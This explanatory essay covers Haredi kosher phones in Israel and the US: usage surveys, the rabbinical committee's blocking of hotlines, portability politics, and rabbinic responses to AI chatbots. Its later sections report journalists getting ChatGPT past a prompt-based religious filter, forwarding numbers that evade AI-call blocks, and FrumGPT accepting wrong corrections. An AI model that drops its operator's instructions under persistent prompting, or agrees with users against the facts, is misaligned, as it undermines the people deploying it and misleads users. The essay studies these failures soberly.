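Estimates of how many Haredim use the internet differ by almost 20 points between surveys a year apart. Using the bureau's 2020 data, INSS gives 61% and the Israel Democracy Institute's *Two Thirds of Ultra-Orthodox Are Online* gives 64%. The Israel Internet Association's *Internet and The Ultra-Orthodox Community In Israel* (2022) gives about 80%, from telephone interviews with 795 Haredim that were held in 2021, according to Green's *Survey* (2022). The association counted people who went online at work, at paid internet stations or at terminals in synagogues, some of whom might not have called themselves internet users if asked a more general question.

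| Data from | Haredim online | Phone use | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 39% | about 15% used mobile internet before the permission | Regev and Miletzky; INSS |
| 2016 | 49% | 21% had a smartphone | Israel National News |
| 2020 | 61–64% | 30% used mobile internet | INSS; Israel Democracy Institute |
| 2021 | about 80% | 14.7% went online by mobile phone | Israel Internet Association |
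| 2024 | 68–69% | 39% used WhatsApp | Regev and Miletzky; Cahaner and Malach |

The association's 14.7% for mobile phones is half the bureau's figure from the year before. The association's percentages for devices and places seem to add up to 100, so it may have recorded only the main way each person went online. Respondents may also have been unwilling to tell a stranger on the telephone that they had a smartphone. Sephardi Haredim, whose families came mostly from the Middle East and North Africa, reported the most mobile use, at about 20%, and Hasidim the least, at about 11%.

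The newest figures suggest that growth in internet use has levelled off, but the bureau changed its question in 2023 to leave out browsing on smartphones, so someone who goes online only with a second phone would now count as offline. WhatsApp use better indicates how many people have gone beyond the basic kosher phone, which can't run it. The share of Haredim using WhatsApp rose from 29% in 2020 to 39% in 2023 and stayed there in 2024. Some approved smartphones include WhatsApp, so these figures don't show how many people are breaking a rule.

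### Whether the limits failed

Yoaz Hendel, the communications minister who tried to loosen the kosher number rules, argued from the bureau's 2020 data that kosher phone programmes were obsolete. He said most Haredim were already online without the rabbis knowing. The Tzarich Iyun essay, written from inside the community, comes close to this view. It describes the kosher number as almost meaningless as a badge, because it doesn't show whether its holder avoids the internet.

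INSS draws the opposite conclusion from the same data, that most Haredim who went online did so in ways their rabbis accepted, mainly to earn a living. In 2020, 70% of Haredim had no mobile phone with internet access, and 85% stayed off social networks such as Facebook and Instagram. In 2021, the Askaria Institute, a research company, found that about 78% of Haredi home internet connections were filtered.

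Many Haredim seem to want limits for their own reasons, regardless of what the community imposes. The best support for this reading comes from the Israel Internet Association's survey. The vast majority of respondents with filters did not want access to the blocked services, and about half had chosen NetFree, the strictest filter. More than 80% of all respondents worried about becoming addicted to the internet or wasting time on it, while only 34% worried that it would hurt their family's chances of a marriage match or a school place.

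But the contented filter users could not include people who had already given up their filters, like the friends David described to Spiriton. A filtered home connection also restrains only the people who use it. In 2020 just 43% of Haredi families had any home internet connection, and there is no comparable figure for filters on phones. According to the Tzarich Iyun essay, many Haredi smartphones have no filter.

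The low figure for social networks also depends on what counts as a social network. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, half of Haredi internet users used them in 2020. That would be about a third of all Haredim, twice what INSS's numbers imply. The institute probably included WhatsApp, which 46% of Haredi internet users had. If the rabbis' concern is private contact that nobody can supervise, WhatsApp matters at least as much as Facebook.

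People disagree about why Haredim prefer computers. In the 2016 survey, 56% of Haredi internet users went online only by computer and 4% only by smartphone. The Jewish Press suggested that a computer is easier to hide, because it can stay in the basement, whereas a smartphone that beeps in synagogue alerts everyone there. Regev and Miletzky think that families like being able to put the computer where everyone sees the screen. The survey figures are consistent with both explanations.

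Limits on children appear to hold better than limits on adults. Only 13% of Haredi children and teenagers used the internet in 2020, compared with 75% of other Jewish Israelis, according to the Israel Democracy Institute. Haredi parents were also more likely to restrict their children's access. If the 13% figure is based on parents' reports, it will miss cases like the student who used his father's phone.

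Much of the disagreement about adults comes down to which rule to judge them by. In 2005 the rabbis allowed phones only for calls, and by that standard the 30% with mobile internet in 2020 were a large failure. After 2014, people could have a filtered smartphone for work, and an unknown share of the 30% had one. A man who already had such a phone could start complying without changing anything he did. Compliance therefore looks better under the new rule partly because the rabbis moved the limit closer to what people were doing.

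The basic kosher phone has stayed fairly well limited to what the committee allowed. A few incidents and accusations involve altered handsets, but people who wanted more generally got it elsewhere, and Haredim treat second phones as an ordinary fact of life.

### Why the penalties became harsher

Rosenberg and Blondheim attribute the harsh sanctions to the new danger brought by the smartphone. Haredi leaders had already contained the first "cellphone danger" with the kosher phone.

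The limits of certification help explain why this second threat led to penalties. The committee's contracts with the carriers don't cover a smartphone on an ordinary line, and its owner has no reason to submit it for approval. The rabbis could still reach the owner through the school, the synagogue and the matchmaker, and they did. Offering approved smartphones gave people a permitted choice but couldn't make anyone give up an unfiltered phone.

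Shlomo Fischer, a sociologist quoted by Religion News Service, thought the rabbis were afraid of losing their authority, which had been slipping since they opposed social distancing during the pandemic. Rabbis also defended the kosher number as a sign of membership. Rabbi Menachem Stein, a prominent campaigner, compared it to a skullcap, which shows passers-by that the wearer is a believer. On that view, someone who hides a smartphone is misrepresenting himself to his neighbours, who may mind that more than the browsing.

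Harsher penalties don't necessarily reduce smartphone ownership, because parents can satisfy a school with a kosher number and still own a smartphone. Many schools also require parents to declare that they have no computer at home before enrolling a child, according to Regev and Miletzky, yet 64% of Haredi families own one.

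## Who controls the kosher phone certifier

The sanctions that keep Haredim on kosher lines also protect the Rabbinical Committee from pressure by its subscribers. Someone who objects to the committee's decisions can leave only by giving up a kosher number, and their child may then lose a place at school. The committee has therefore had little to fear from subscribers when it blocked numbers unrelated to pornography or dating, including crisis hotlines.

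### Blocked hotlines

In 2013 Ynet found that kosher phones could not reach the national rape crisis lines, 1202 for women and 1203 for men, or ERAN, an emotional distress hotline. Police, fire and ambulance numbers still worked. The Forward's *Kosher Phones Block Rape Crisis Hotline* explained that a March 2012 law had made calls to all these numbers free and kept them out of phones' call logs to protect callers' privacy. But the Communications Ministry, which was responsible for enforcing the law, let the committee choose which numbers to block. ERAN set up a separate number for kosher phones, but callers had to pay for it, so the call may have shown up on a bill that someone else in the family opened. One angry Haredi user wondered whether the committee would next allow calls only to Haredi rescue organisations.

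The committee has also blocked government welfare agencies and secular groups that help people leave the community, according to The Times of Israel's *‘Kosher’ phone freedom policy changes are hard to swallow for ultra-Orthodox rabbis*. Rabbis prefer to deal with sexual and domestic violence inside the community, which would explain the blocks on support centres, but not why subscribers couldn't call medical clinics or the Health Ministry. *High Court Snuffs Out Hope for Tech-Savvy Haredim*, a 2022 opinion piece from the Jewish People Policy Institute in Jerusalem, argues that the committee blocks such numbers just because it can. Some of these blocks may have been accidents, since the committee sometimes blocks whole ranges of numbers at once. But the blocks on the crisis lines were deliberate, given the committee's threat to the carriers in 2013.

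In June 2021 the Israeli Reform Movement and several LGBTQ+ organisations petitioned the High Court to stop the committee from blocking LGBTQ+ helplines. Yoaz Hendel, the communications minister, responded on Twitter by promising that all citizens would have access to communications infrastructure. The Jerusalem Post noted that he was talking about people's right to keep their number when they leave the committee's service, and that he hadn't said whether he would stop the blocking.

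The next month Hendel barred the committee from blocking welfare services and state institutions, including the call centres of Israel's health insurers. He also required carriers to record each request to block a number and the reason given, and to publish the blocked numbers and the organisations they belonged to. Hendel said that Haredim paid more, received less and suffered arbitrary blocks, and that publication would keep irrelevant considerations out of the decisions, as The Jerusalem Post reported.

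Five years later, people with kosher phones apparently still couldn't call some public services. In 2026 Army Radio reported that carriers were blocking tens of thousands of numbers, affecting about half a million Haredim. According to The Jerusalem Post, the blocked numbers included a suicide prevention hotline, the Child Welfare Council, an organisation for disabled soldiers and victims of hostilities, the military courts and the military prosecutor's office. The head of a phone company had reported 1.2 million blocked numbers in 2019, so Army Radio may have counted only certain kinds. If Hendel's rules were still in force, several of these blocks broke them.

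Rami Levy Communications, one of the carriers, told Army Radio that the committee alone decides what to block. The company said it doesn't initiate or order blocks, that the committee is independent, and that subscribers agree in their contracts to let the committee block numbers at its discretion. It added that it obeys the law, regularly publishes the blocked numbers and gains nothing from the blocks. Army Radio approached many other carriers, but they didn't respond.

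Rami Levy's account fits what is known of the contracts. But the carriers signed those contracts too, and their equipment blocks the calls. If a woman can't reach a suicide hotline, her carrier denies responsibility for the decision, and she can't leave the committee's control without changing her number.

### From the 2007 exemption to the 2024 law

An amendment to Israel's Communications Law that took effect in 2007 let mobile customers keep their numbers when they changed carriers. According to Tzarich Iyun, the state exempted kosher numbers under pressure from Haredi parties, so subscribers could keep theirs only by staying on a kosher plan.

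Hendel wanted to end the exemption. In late 2021 he got a legal opinion from Israel's Competition Authority, which recommended breaking up the committee's control. That November dozens of senior rabbis from across the Haredi world visited his office to ask him to drop the plan, which they called a matter of life and death. Israeli politicians usually go to the rabbis, so the visit showed how worried the rabbis were.

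In early 2022 Hendel announced that anyone over 18 could keep a kosher number when moving to an ordinary plan, even with a smartphone. The age limit would have preserved parents' control over their children's lines. Israel National News reported that he made the decision official about a month later, with a start date of 31 July. By then protests in Jerusalem had turned violent. Moshe Gafni, who led the Haredi party United Torah Judaism, called Hendel a "rude dictator" with no public backing, according to The Times of Israel's *Despite Haredi ire, minister OKs full number mobility on kosher phone lines*. One rabbi called the reform *shmad*, a term for a foreign ruler's attempt to make Jews abandon their religion.

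The committee took its case to the Supreme Court. Israel National News reported that supporters held a prayer gathering at the Western Wall the night before the hearing. Haredi members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, also sued, according to Al-Monitor (2022). That summer, an interim court order postponed the reform by several months. Because the government was about to leave office, JPPI expected the delay to end the reform, and it did. Haredi parties returned to government after the autumn election.

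In July 2024 the Knesset wrote the old restriction into law, so anyone who leaves a kosher plan for an ordinary one must again give up their phone number. The vote was partly a trade, according to The Jerusalem Post. National Security Minister Itamar Ben-Gvir told his party to support the bill, and in return the Haredi parties voted to move a unit that enforces planning and construction laws into his ministry. Officials from the finance and communications ministries and the Competition Authority had opposed the bill.

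The restriction seems to have held since then. A reseller's guide from January 2026 still listed separate kosher ranges, and the Knesset has begun to adapt other services to kosher phones. In December 2025 it voted 72 to 0 in a first reading for a bill that would require public bodies such as the tax authority to send recorded voice messages to people whose phones can't receive texts. The Yeshiva World's *Knesset Advances Bill Requiring Government Provide Voice Messages* quoted the sponsor, Yisrael Eichler, as calling this "basic accessibility". The law would remove one reason to carry a second phone, but people would still need texts for bank login codes.

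The politics of kosher phones remain bitter. At a High Court hearing in August 2026, Yitzhak Amit, the president of the Supreme Court, said that a significant share of Haredim carry two phones, a kosher one for show and a "real" one. The Yeshiva World's *“Arrogance:” Shas Party Slams Justice Amit Over Remarks About Kosher Phones* (2026) reported that Shas, a Haredi party, called his remarks brazen and mocking. The Haredi news site Kikar HaShabbat noted that the case was about radio stations. His comment therefore changed nothing for kosher phones.

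### The case against the committee

Critics object first to the committee's secrecy. JPPI describes it as a monopoly that a few power brokers run "in the shadows", and Hendel's publication rule was meant to address that secrecy. A business that kosher phones can't reach might learn from the recorded reason whether the committee objected to its content or had some other motive. According to The Jerusalem Post, the committee has blocked various kinds of businesses, and one purpose of the reform was to weaken its ability to pursue its own commercial and political interests.

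The committee's market power may also raise prices. The officials who opposed the 2024 bill warned that it could create monopolies in kosher devices and kosher phone service. Pricing has also tied subscribers to the system at times. The Tzarich Iyun essay describes a kosher plan its author had from 2008 to 2015, whose 500 free minutes covered only calls to other kosher phones. Other calls cost half a shekel a minute, so the author spoke freely with people on kosher lines and made other calls only when necessary. Under such a plan, a person who left the kosher range would have become more expensive to call for friends and relatives still on it.

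Prices can fall even with a single certifier, though. When Golan Telecom entered the kosher market, it cut SIM prices by 40% and offered light users a plan for 9.99 shekels a month. The established carriers then lowered their prices too, according to Haredim 10's *Breaking the market*. Weak competition between carriers had apparently kept prices high, apart from whatever the committee's fees added.

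Kosher numbers also make surveillance easier. The committee can't see from a number what its owner does online, but a school or a neighbour can use it to tell who has left the system. The 2024 law also gave Haredi institutions formal ways to check that people use kosher phones, according to The Yeshiva World, and critics feared that this would entrench communal surveillance. JPPI described a more intrusive proposal from 2022 for a SIM card that would let whoever controlled it monitor a user's digital activity. JPPI worried that if enough people adopted the card, nobody could remain Haredi without one.

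JPPI concedes that nobody forces anyone to join the kosher system, but argues that people born into the community who want to stay have no real choice. Hendel told The Jerusalem Post that Israel could have "no autonomies" and that the kosher phone system operated outside law and order.

### The case for a visible number range

Defenders reply that the system is a voluntary standard and can't work if nobody can tell who follows it. Haredi politicians argued in 2024 that people were free to join or stay out, and that the law protected an arrangement many citizens wanted. Menachem Stein, the campaigner who compared the kosher number to a skullcap, also called it a brand that outsiders must not steal. He said the number would be useless if people could move it to an iPhone.

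Hendel presented the reform as convenient for people who wanted to switch and harmless to everyone else. Stein's argument gives a reason it could harm the people who stayed. Once some kosher numbers are used on smartphones, a school can no longer infer from a parent's number what kind of phone they have, and parents who kept a basic phone lose an easy way to show it. Most certifiers would object if customers could move the certifier's mark to a product the certifier had never examined.

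Some rabbis valued the separation itself. At the meeting with Hendel, the leader of the Vizhnitz Hasidim said that kosher and non-kosher phones could not mix, like oil and water. Another rabbi called the kosher phone a kind of ghetto, where the community lived among itself and wanted to keep doing so. The rabbis presented this as a way of life that people had chosen, though outsiders may hear an admission of what the critics allege.

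Dismantling the range from outside could also backfire. Shlomo Black, who wrote the INSS analysis, thought that Haredim, like other minorities, harden their positions when the state tries to impose change. The Haredi parties were in opposition when Hendel acted, so many Haredim already felt excluded. Black wanted the state to make the committee more transparent without unduly restricting the community's freedom to live by its principles.

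Black's position separates the committee's power over the number range from its power to block calls, which the political fight tended to treat as one. The committee needs the range to show who belongs to the system, but it can do that without blocking a suicide hotline. The state could protect calls to public services and leave the range alone, as Hendel's 2021 rules did. Enforcing this is difficult because subscribers who can't easily leave have little leverage over the committee. The ministry therefore has to check the blocklists itself, and the Army Radio report suggests that it hasn't done so very well.

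Many Haredim already had a smartphone as a second phone, which weakens both sides' claims about the reform. The Tzarich Iyun essay predicts that letting people keep their numbers would mostly save them the cost of another phone. If so, Hendel was offering Haredim less freedom than he suggested, and the rabbis were defending a sign that had already lost much of its meaning.

### How Haredim saw the reform

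*Do mobile phone numbers have politics?*, a Ben-Gurion University study by Tamar Ashuri, Malka Shacham and Dvora Vidmann, draws on 1,905 forum posts and gives the closest view of the debate among Haredim themselves. Posters saw kosher numbers as powerful, and the researchers conclude from this that the numbers help draw both material and symbolic boundaries around the community.

The material boundary is easy to see in call prices, blocked businesses and school places. The symbolic boundary is closer to what Stein meant by a brand. Ordinary members recognised both, so it is hard to treat the dispute as a quarrel between a minister and a few rabbis. But we can't estimate from posts on a single forum what share of Haredim supported the reform.

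Other evidence is mixed. Black found most Haredi groups united against the reform. The Tzarich Iyun essay, published the same month, says it had been hard to rally people to the campaign, perhaps because so many had two phones and the committee had abused its power over the years. Both could be true if leaders and organised groups opposed the reform while many of their followers cared less.

Esty Shushan, who founded the Haredi feminist organisation Nivcharot, told Religion News Service that the committee shouldn't block emergency numbers. But she also opposed the wide use of smartphones because they take people's time and attention. She used one herself and wished she didn't have to. She would presumably have welcomed a certifier that blocked the internet but not the helplines.

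### A rival committee in Israel

Such a certifier nearly appeared in 2022, when Rabbi Gershon Edelstein, a leading head of a non-Hasidic yeshiva, set up the Bnei Torah Committee for the Kashrut of Telephones. *Rabbi Edelstein established an alternative body* (Green, 2022) reports that Ger, the Hasidic movement that later restricted its followers' use of AI, controlled the existing committee. Edelstein's group first tried to reach an agreement with that committee, but decided the committee would not look after every community's needs.

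The new group planned fresh carrier contracts that would comply with Hendel's reform and still keep phones kosher. It also worked through the courts to cancel the reform, even though the reform had given it an opening. If customers could move their numbers, the old committee would lose much of its hold over them, and a second certifier could compete.

Edelstein's supporters don't seem to have wanted lasting competition. The Haredi newspaper Yated Ne'eman told readers to follow only the new committee and predicted that the whole Haredi public would unite under it. A takeover might have changed which rabbis decided on blocks but left subscribers just as dependent on them. But the court suspended the reform that summer, and in 2026 Rami Levy still named the original committee as the body that decides.

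### Several certifiers in the United States

No single committee controls kosher phones in the United States. The Technology Awareness Group (TAG), a mostly volunteer non-profit network, certifies them and also installs filters on phones and computers. It had 55 offices worldwide by January 2025, up from 40 five years earlier. The Va'ad HaKehillos also certifies devices, and Star-K did so briefly in 2013.

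American carriers don't enforce a rabbinical blocklist across their networks, so the limits have to be built mainly into the handset and its software. A customer can ask a carrier to turn off texting and data. Chad Hage, who developed the phone that Star-K certified, told VIN News that these carrier blocks often didn't work and were fairly easy to get around, but he was selling his phone as the alternative. An American certifier could still approve a filter that blocks a helpline, but the block would affect only phones with that filter. Their owners could switch to another certified phone without changing their number.

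Competition could make certifiers either more lenient or stricter. A maker refused by one certifier can try another, which gives certifiers a reason to ask for less. Hage approached several agencies because he thought a certificate would help sales. Most didn't know how to assess a phone, but Star-K agreed. Buyers can push certifiers to be stricter by ignoring marks they consider lax. One reader of the VIN News article, possibly joking, wrote that Star-K sounded less strict than the Orthodox Union, a larger food certifier. Star-K had its reputation in food certification to protect, which may help explain why it withdrew the phone's certificate once it learned of a way round the limits.

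The effect on price is harder to judge. Hage's phone cost $49.99 and worked with a SIM card from any GSM carrier, so a buyer could keep an existing plan or pay $30 a month for unlimited calls. Certified handsets in Israel once cost noticeably more than uncertified ones, but the two markets differ in too many ways to attribute any price difference to competition between certifiers. Golan's cuts show that competition between carriers can also lower prices substantially.

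Having several certifiers also makes it harder to know which phones to trust. In Israel a parent needs to recognise only one committee's stamp and number ranges, while an American school has to decide which marks to accept and then check the phones. Zvi Goldberg, the rabbi who certified Hage's phone, said schools and camps had no way to verify what students' own phones could do. He hoped a recognisable certified model would help.

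American communities can still punish people who break the rules, even without a monopoly certifier or a reserved number range. In 2005 Orthodox leaders in Lakewood, New Jersey, adopted a policy under which private Orthodox schools could dismiss children who had internet access. But a Lakewood school can't tell from the first digits of a family's phone number whether the phone is kosher, so it has to inspect the phone or take the parents' word.

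## Chatbots on kosher phones and behind religious filters

Any phone that makes calls can now reach a chatbot, so a Lakewood school can inspect a student's phone, find a valid certificate and no browser, and still not know whether the student talks to a chatbot through it.

### Calling and texting an AI

In December 2024 OpenAI opened a phone number that let callers talk to ChatGPT. MacRumors' *You Can Now Call 1-800-ChatGPT Using a Phone Line* (2024) reported that people could call from any US number, including landlines, and got 15 minutes free without an account. OpenAI wanted to reach people with no computer or smartphone at hand, and it demonstrated the service on a flip phone and a rotary phone, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lets Users Dial ChatGPT From Any Phone*. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* describes one caller, Lewis Wengerd, an Amish man whose church bans smartphones, who used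 his flip phone to research an excavating machine.

A user can call a chatbot from a kosher phone without altering the phone. This is an odd kind of circumvention, because the phone does only what its certifier approved. Its makers removed the browser and the apps but had to leave voice calls, so the certificate remains accurate. But the rules for kosher phones were based on the assumption that a call leads to a person or a recording, and that a list of blocked numbers could deal with the worst of those.

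In spring 2023, the rabbinical court of Skver, a Hasidic movement based in New Square, New York, banned AI in any form. More than a year and a half before OpenAI opened its number, the court's letter warned that people could use AI by text message and on "even simple phones", VINnews reported. All 16 members of the court signed it, according to Shtetl's *Skver bans followers from using artificial intelligence* (2023). Yossi Gestetner, a marketing executive active in the Hasidic community, thought the decree unusual because it singled out one technology. In The Forward's *There is no Hasidic ban on tech*, he said the closest precedent he knew was the ban on television in the 1950s.

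### The Lakewood meeting

Other American rabbis discussed telephone AI on 4 January 2026, at an emergency meeting in a Lakewood wedding hall called by Elya Ber Wachtfogel, who heads a yeshiva in South Fallsburg, New York. Lakewood Alerts' *Gedolei Yisroel Convene in Lakewood for Emergency Gathering to Address AI Dangers* reports that the rabbis talked for several hours and worried most about chat services available on standard home and mobile phones. They thought these services could cause addiction, foster deceptive emotional "relationships" and lead young people into serious sins.

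The rabbis agreed to hold a day of prayer and fasting, when schools would tell students to stop calling and texting AI. They also resolved to promote phones and phone lines that block it. Nobody had to obey them, because traditionalist Orthodox Judaism has no central governing body, as Byron (2026) points out in *The Jewish Case Against AI*. Some other Haredi groups mocked the meeting and argued that AI has kosher uses. In *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?*, Keene doubted that the fast would take place.

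Keene compares the meeting to one in 2012, when about 40,000 Haredi men filled a New York baseball stadium to hear rabbis condemn the internet. Ayala Fader, who wrote a book about technology in Haredi communities, told him that the rabbis had first wanted to ban it entirely and settled for filters when they realised a ban was impossible.

A total ban on AI looks no more likely. In an informal 2025 survey by Ruth Tsuria of Seton Hall University, 94% of ultra-Orthodox respondents in the United States used AI at least once a week, and two thirds asked it about religious law. The Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il reported these figures in August 2026. People who answer an informal survey about AI are probably keener on it than their neighbours, so the true share may be much lower, but weekly use would still be common at half the reported rate.

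Some leaders have turned to social enforcement. In May 2026 Aaron Teitelbaum, who leads one of the two branches of Satmar, the largest Hasidic group, gave an emergency address to Satmar institutions around the world. He said families had been able to keep computers, videos and smartphones out of the home, but that AI was already on every phone there, including kosher ones. According to Israel National News, he told anyone who knew of an AI user to report that person to their institution.

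### Blocking AI numbers one phone at a time

Phone companies in the United States had started working on technical measures by the time of the Lakewood meeting. Three days after it, Let's Talk Tech (2026), a bulletin for Orthodox educators, recommended a TCL phone with Koshertek's block on AI calls. Parents could buy the phone from SafeCell with the block installed, or buy one without it and take it to TAG. SafeCell also sponsored the bulletin, which therefore had a conflict of interest. Phones from another brand, Ani Choma, still had no protection against AI calls.

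By 20 February the bulletin linked to a list of AI-blocked phones, covering models certified by TAG and by the Va'ad HaKehillos. Let's Talk Tech's *AI Chatbots* (2026) named four brands with at least one blocked model (TCL, FIG, Wonder Phone and POM). It said that Kyocera models would follow, but that the FIG Mini, a small phone, still had problems. This was fairly quick, given that each company had to write and distribute its own software.

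But a block in a phone's software works only after the phone has installed it. The January bulletin had warned that some yeshiva students were avoiding an update to the FIG 2, for instance by leaving the phone in battery-saver mode, because the update would close a loophole they were using. That loophole had no stated connection with AI, but students could avoid an AI block in the same way.

Companies can also add AI to apps that rabbis have already accepted. In Williamsburg, a Hasidic neighbourhood of Brooklyn, a customer asked Baruch Kahana of TAG to remove the AI assistant from WhatsApp, the first such request in his ten years of making devices kosher. KosherCell, which sells filtered smartphones, blocks WhatsApp's AI features on its Samsung and Pixel models. It also turns off RCS, a newer kind of text messaging, because RCS can bring Google's Gemini chatbot into the messages app. A certifier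 who approved either app a few years ago would have to examine it again.

The February bulletin acknowledges another gap in the blocks on AI calls. Someone can set up a forwarding number that passes calls on to a chatbot. Only the forwarding number is visible to the phone, and that number isn't on its list. According to the bulletin, anyone can create such a number and nobody can realistically track them all.

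The bulletin still advised yeshivas to block the main AI numbers on their own phone lines. It predicted that a short list would solve the vast majority of the problem, because there are very few of these numbers and forwarding numbers are hard to find. Blocking them would probably stop a student who calls on impulse. It is less likely to stop one who is willing to keep his phone in battery-saver mode to protect a loophole, since he needs only one friend with a working number. TAG's founder, Nechemia Gottlieb, has conceded that nobody can yet control these technologies effectively, and he regards them as a test of faith sent from above.

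### What Israel's network can do

Israel National News explained the alarm in Lakewood partly by comparison with Israel, where a rabbinical committee can block numbers on kosher lines. The United States has no equivalent. If the Israeli committee adds a new AI number to its blocklist, carriers will block it on every kosher line, and subscribers won't have to install anything. To block the same number, American rabbis have to ask each handset company to write an update and then get thousands of owners to install it.

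Israel's basic kosher phones also have no text messaging, so services that answer by text can't reach them. The rabbis banned texting long before chatbots were available by text. Some American kosher phones allow texting, and AI texting services accounted for part of the urgency that Keene found in Lakewood.

In Israel, the committee can still block only the numbers it knows about. A forwarding number there would look like any private subscriber's until somebody reported it. Leaders of Ger, the Hasidic movement that controlled the committee in 2022, have since warned that AI is a danger even on kosher phones, so they evidently don't think the network keeps AI out. Israel National News describes the blocking mechanism but doesn't report that the committee has used it against AI numbers.

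A stricter search for AI numbers could also make the committee's overblocking worse. If the committee can't find individual forwarding numbers, it may block whole ranges, as it has done before. Subscribers can phone the committee to ask it to unblock a number, according to Cellular Israel's customer pages, but someone trying to reach a crisis line may not want to explain why.

Blocking by number will get harder as ordinary organisations put AI on their phone lines. In November 2026 Clalit, Israel's largest health fund, announced a conversational phone system that will help kosher phone users sort symptoms, book appointments and prepare for doctor visits. The Yeshiva World's *NO SMARTPHONE NEEDED* presents it as a replacement for services that used to require an app or the internet. If the committee blocks Clalit's number, people lose a way to reach their doctor, but allowing it means relying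 on Clalit to keep the conversation on medical matters. Clalit could also change the system at any time without telling anyone.

Religious organisations have begun to run AI phone lines too. In September 2026 Guard Your Eyes, which helps Orthodox Jews with internet addiction, opened an American hotline where an AI answers questions about filters, phones and sexual purity. *Ask It Anything*, a paid promotion in The Yeshiva World, says the answers come from nearly 200 vetted resources. It gives no evidence of how the AI responds when callers ask about other subjects.

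### Kosher.Chat and FrumGPT

The Guard Your Eyes hotline follows a series of filtered chatbots dating back to the Skver ban. Moishy Goldstein had already made an AI chatbot, ChatGPZ, when a friend told him about the ban and suggested a kosher version. He told The Jerusalem Post that he understood the rabbis' concern, since a chatbot could contradict Torah views on anything from geology to abortion and present its answer as fact. Within days he launched Kosher.Chat, which was meant for everyday questions and not for rulings on religious law. The Skver rabbis had left no exception for it.

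Kosher.Chat ran on an OpenAI model. Goldstein said it could draw on whatever that model had learned in training, plus what he added in response to users' feedback. The forbidden knowledge was therefore still in the model, and Kosher.Chat blocked users from reaching it.

When The Jerusalem Post asked for a list of heroes, the ordinary OpenAI chatbot included Gandhi, Martin Luther King and Nelson Mandela among its 20 names, while Kosher.Chat gave Abraham, Moses, King David and Esther. Kosher.Chat's poems about pizza left out pepperoni. When asked what "queer" means, it defined the word and added that Jewish law forbids same-sex relations. That answer might be acceptable to a parent who objects to a child hearing the subject endorsed, but it would not be to one who doesn't want the child to learn the word.

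A certifier would also have to decide which Jewish community's views to use as the standard. On Zionism, Kosher.Chat gave the view of the Lubavitcher Rebbe, the late leader of the Chabad movement, who according to the chatbot had supported it on security grounds. Satmar Hasidim, who reject Zionism on religious grounds, would not consider that answer neutral.

FrumGPT, another chatbot from 2023, worked by text message and was meant especially for communities without the internet. (*Frum* means religiously observant.) Its developer, Eli Hochberg, added rabbinic texts to ChatGPT. The Forward's *Does the Orthodox ChatGPT think women can be rabbis?* found that FrumGPT stayed reliably conservative but got facts wrong. It named three rabbis as sceptics of the coronavirus vaccine, but one had encouraged people to get vaccinated and another had died in 1995. It also accepted the reporter's corrections,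 even when they were wrong.

Hochberg replied that there were "literally trillions of possible outputs" and that every GPT model had this problem. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, but a filter for religious content still doesn't check facts. The people FrumGPT was built for would also have had the most trouble noticing its errors, because they couldn't look anything up online.

Two filter companies that serve Hasidic communities in the New York area, Meshimer and Geder, were more cautious that year. Gold reported in *Prominent Admorim and Rabbonim Join Call to Ban AI Technology* that they told customers they would block every AI site until they found an effective way to filter them. The block was easy to check and very inconvenient for anyone who needed AI at work.

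### A filter test in Bnei Brak

Some filters now let AI through and try to control the conversation. A filter company can't retrain ChatGPT, because OpenAI owns the model and runs it on its own computers. The company can only act on the messages that pass between the user and the model, for example by adding instructions to avoid certain subjects. The model processes these instructions together with the user's text. Blocking a web address stops the page from loading, but an instruction only makes some answers less likely, and a user who persists may still get them. OpenAI can also replace the model at any time, and the new one may follow the same instructions more or less closely than the old one did.

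Spiriton and her colleagues tested ChatGPT in spring 2026 at a computer centre in Bnei Brak that uses a filter of this kind. The filter had once allowed only email and government websites, a list short enough for an examiner to check in an afternoon.

The journalists posed as a yeshiva student with doubts, and after a few minutes the model began discussing forbidden subjects. When the student said he was attracted to men, it told him that many people go through similar experiences, described the possible harm of conversion therapy, explained how to contact support groups, and encouraged him to think more independently of his community. A conversation about God led to theologies without a God. When the student wondered whether to join the army against his rabbis' instructions, the model cited religious law in favour of enlisting and gave him contact details.

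One such conversation getting past the filter disproves a claim that the filter stops them. The test covered several subjects, so the failure wasn't confined to one overlooked word, and it took so little time that a curious student could probably do the same.

But the test can't show how often the filter fails, because Spiriton doesn't say how many attempts the journalists made. She doesn't name the filter either, so readers can't tell whether its competitors do better or whether the company has since fixed the problem. The journalists were also trying to get past the filter. A student might have given up after one refusal, though he would have had months to try again.

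The model's advice to enlist is weaker evidence of what it would tell other students. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, and this student had already said that staying out of the army felt wrong to him. A student who asked for help resisting pressure to enlist might well have received religious sources supporting that choice.

David, the 32-year-old who described his community's AI use to Spiriton, gives some independent support for the result. His filter was meant to block any question about religious law, but he said there was always a way around it.

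### Filters that get in the way of work

David's friends who dropped the stricter filters did so because filtering made AI inefficient for their jobs. Trying to break the filter would not have revealed this problem. Haredi workers in many trades now rely on AI. Rabbi Binyamin Chuta, who strongly opposes AI, told Spiriton that two of his daughters use it regularly, one in graphic design and the other in accounting.

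The two failures are related. A filter company that wants to stop conversations like the ones in Bnei Brak can tell the model to avoid more subjects and to refuse when in doubt, but the model will then also refuse more harmless requests. It might refuse to discuss the human body with a translator working on a medical leaflet, for example. The translator has a deadline and so has a good reason to uninstall the filter. Meanwhile, the student with questions can keep rewording them.

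Someone who removes a filter because it interferes with ChatGPT also loses its protection against pornography and everything else it blocked. A filter that didn't restrict AI might therefore have kept more of the internet filtered for David's friends. The evidence for this is one man's account of a few people, and nobody seems to have counted how many Haredi workers have removed filters for this reason.

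### The Ger rule against conversation

The leaders of Ger avoided having to list forbidden subjects by banning all conversation with AI, even for people who need it to earn a living. In their letter, as reported by Israel National News, they call AI worse than the completely open internet and extend the ban to computers and AI customer service. Followers may use some tools that only generate output, such as pictures, if the tool allows no open-ended interaction and the movement's supervisory centre, Gur Bishlemut, approves it.

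The letter complains that people have found "a new, available and convenient friend" and become addicted to talking with it. Better filters wouldn't satisfy Ger, because a chatbot that never mentioned a forbidden subject would still be that friend. The activists Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed had objected to texting for similar reasons, even when the messages were innocent.

Ger's rule is easier to verify than a list of subjects, at least for simple tools. To check a list, an examiner has to hold conversations and hope that untested ones would go the same way, whereas a check for dialogue can start with a look at the screen. If a design program offers a menu of styles and returns a picture, the user has nowhere to type a question and gets no written reply, even though the underlying model may be able to discuss theology at length. This is close to checking that a phone has no browser,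 and two examiners would usually agree.

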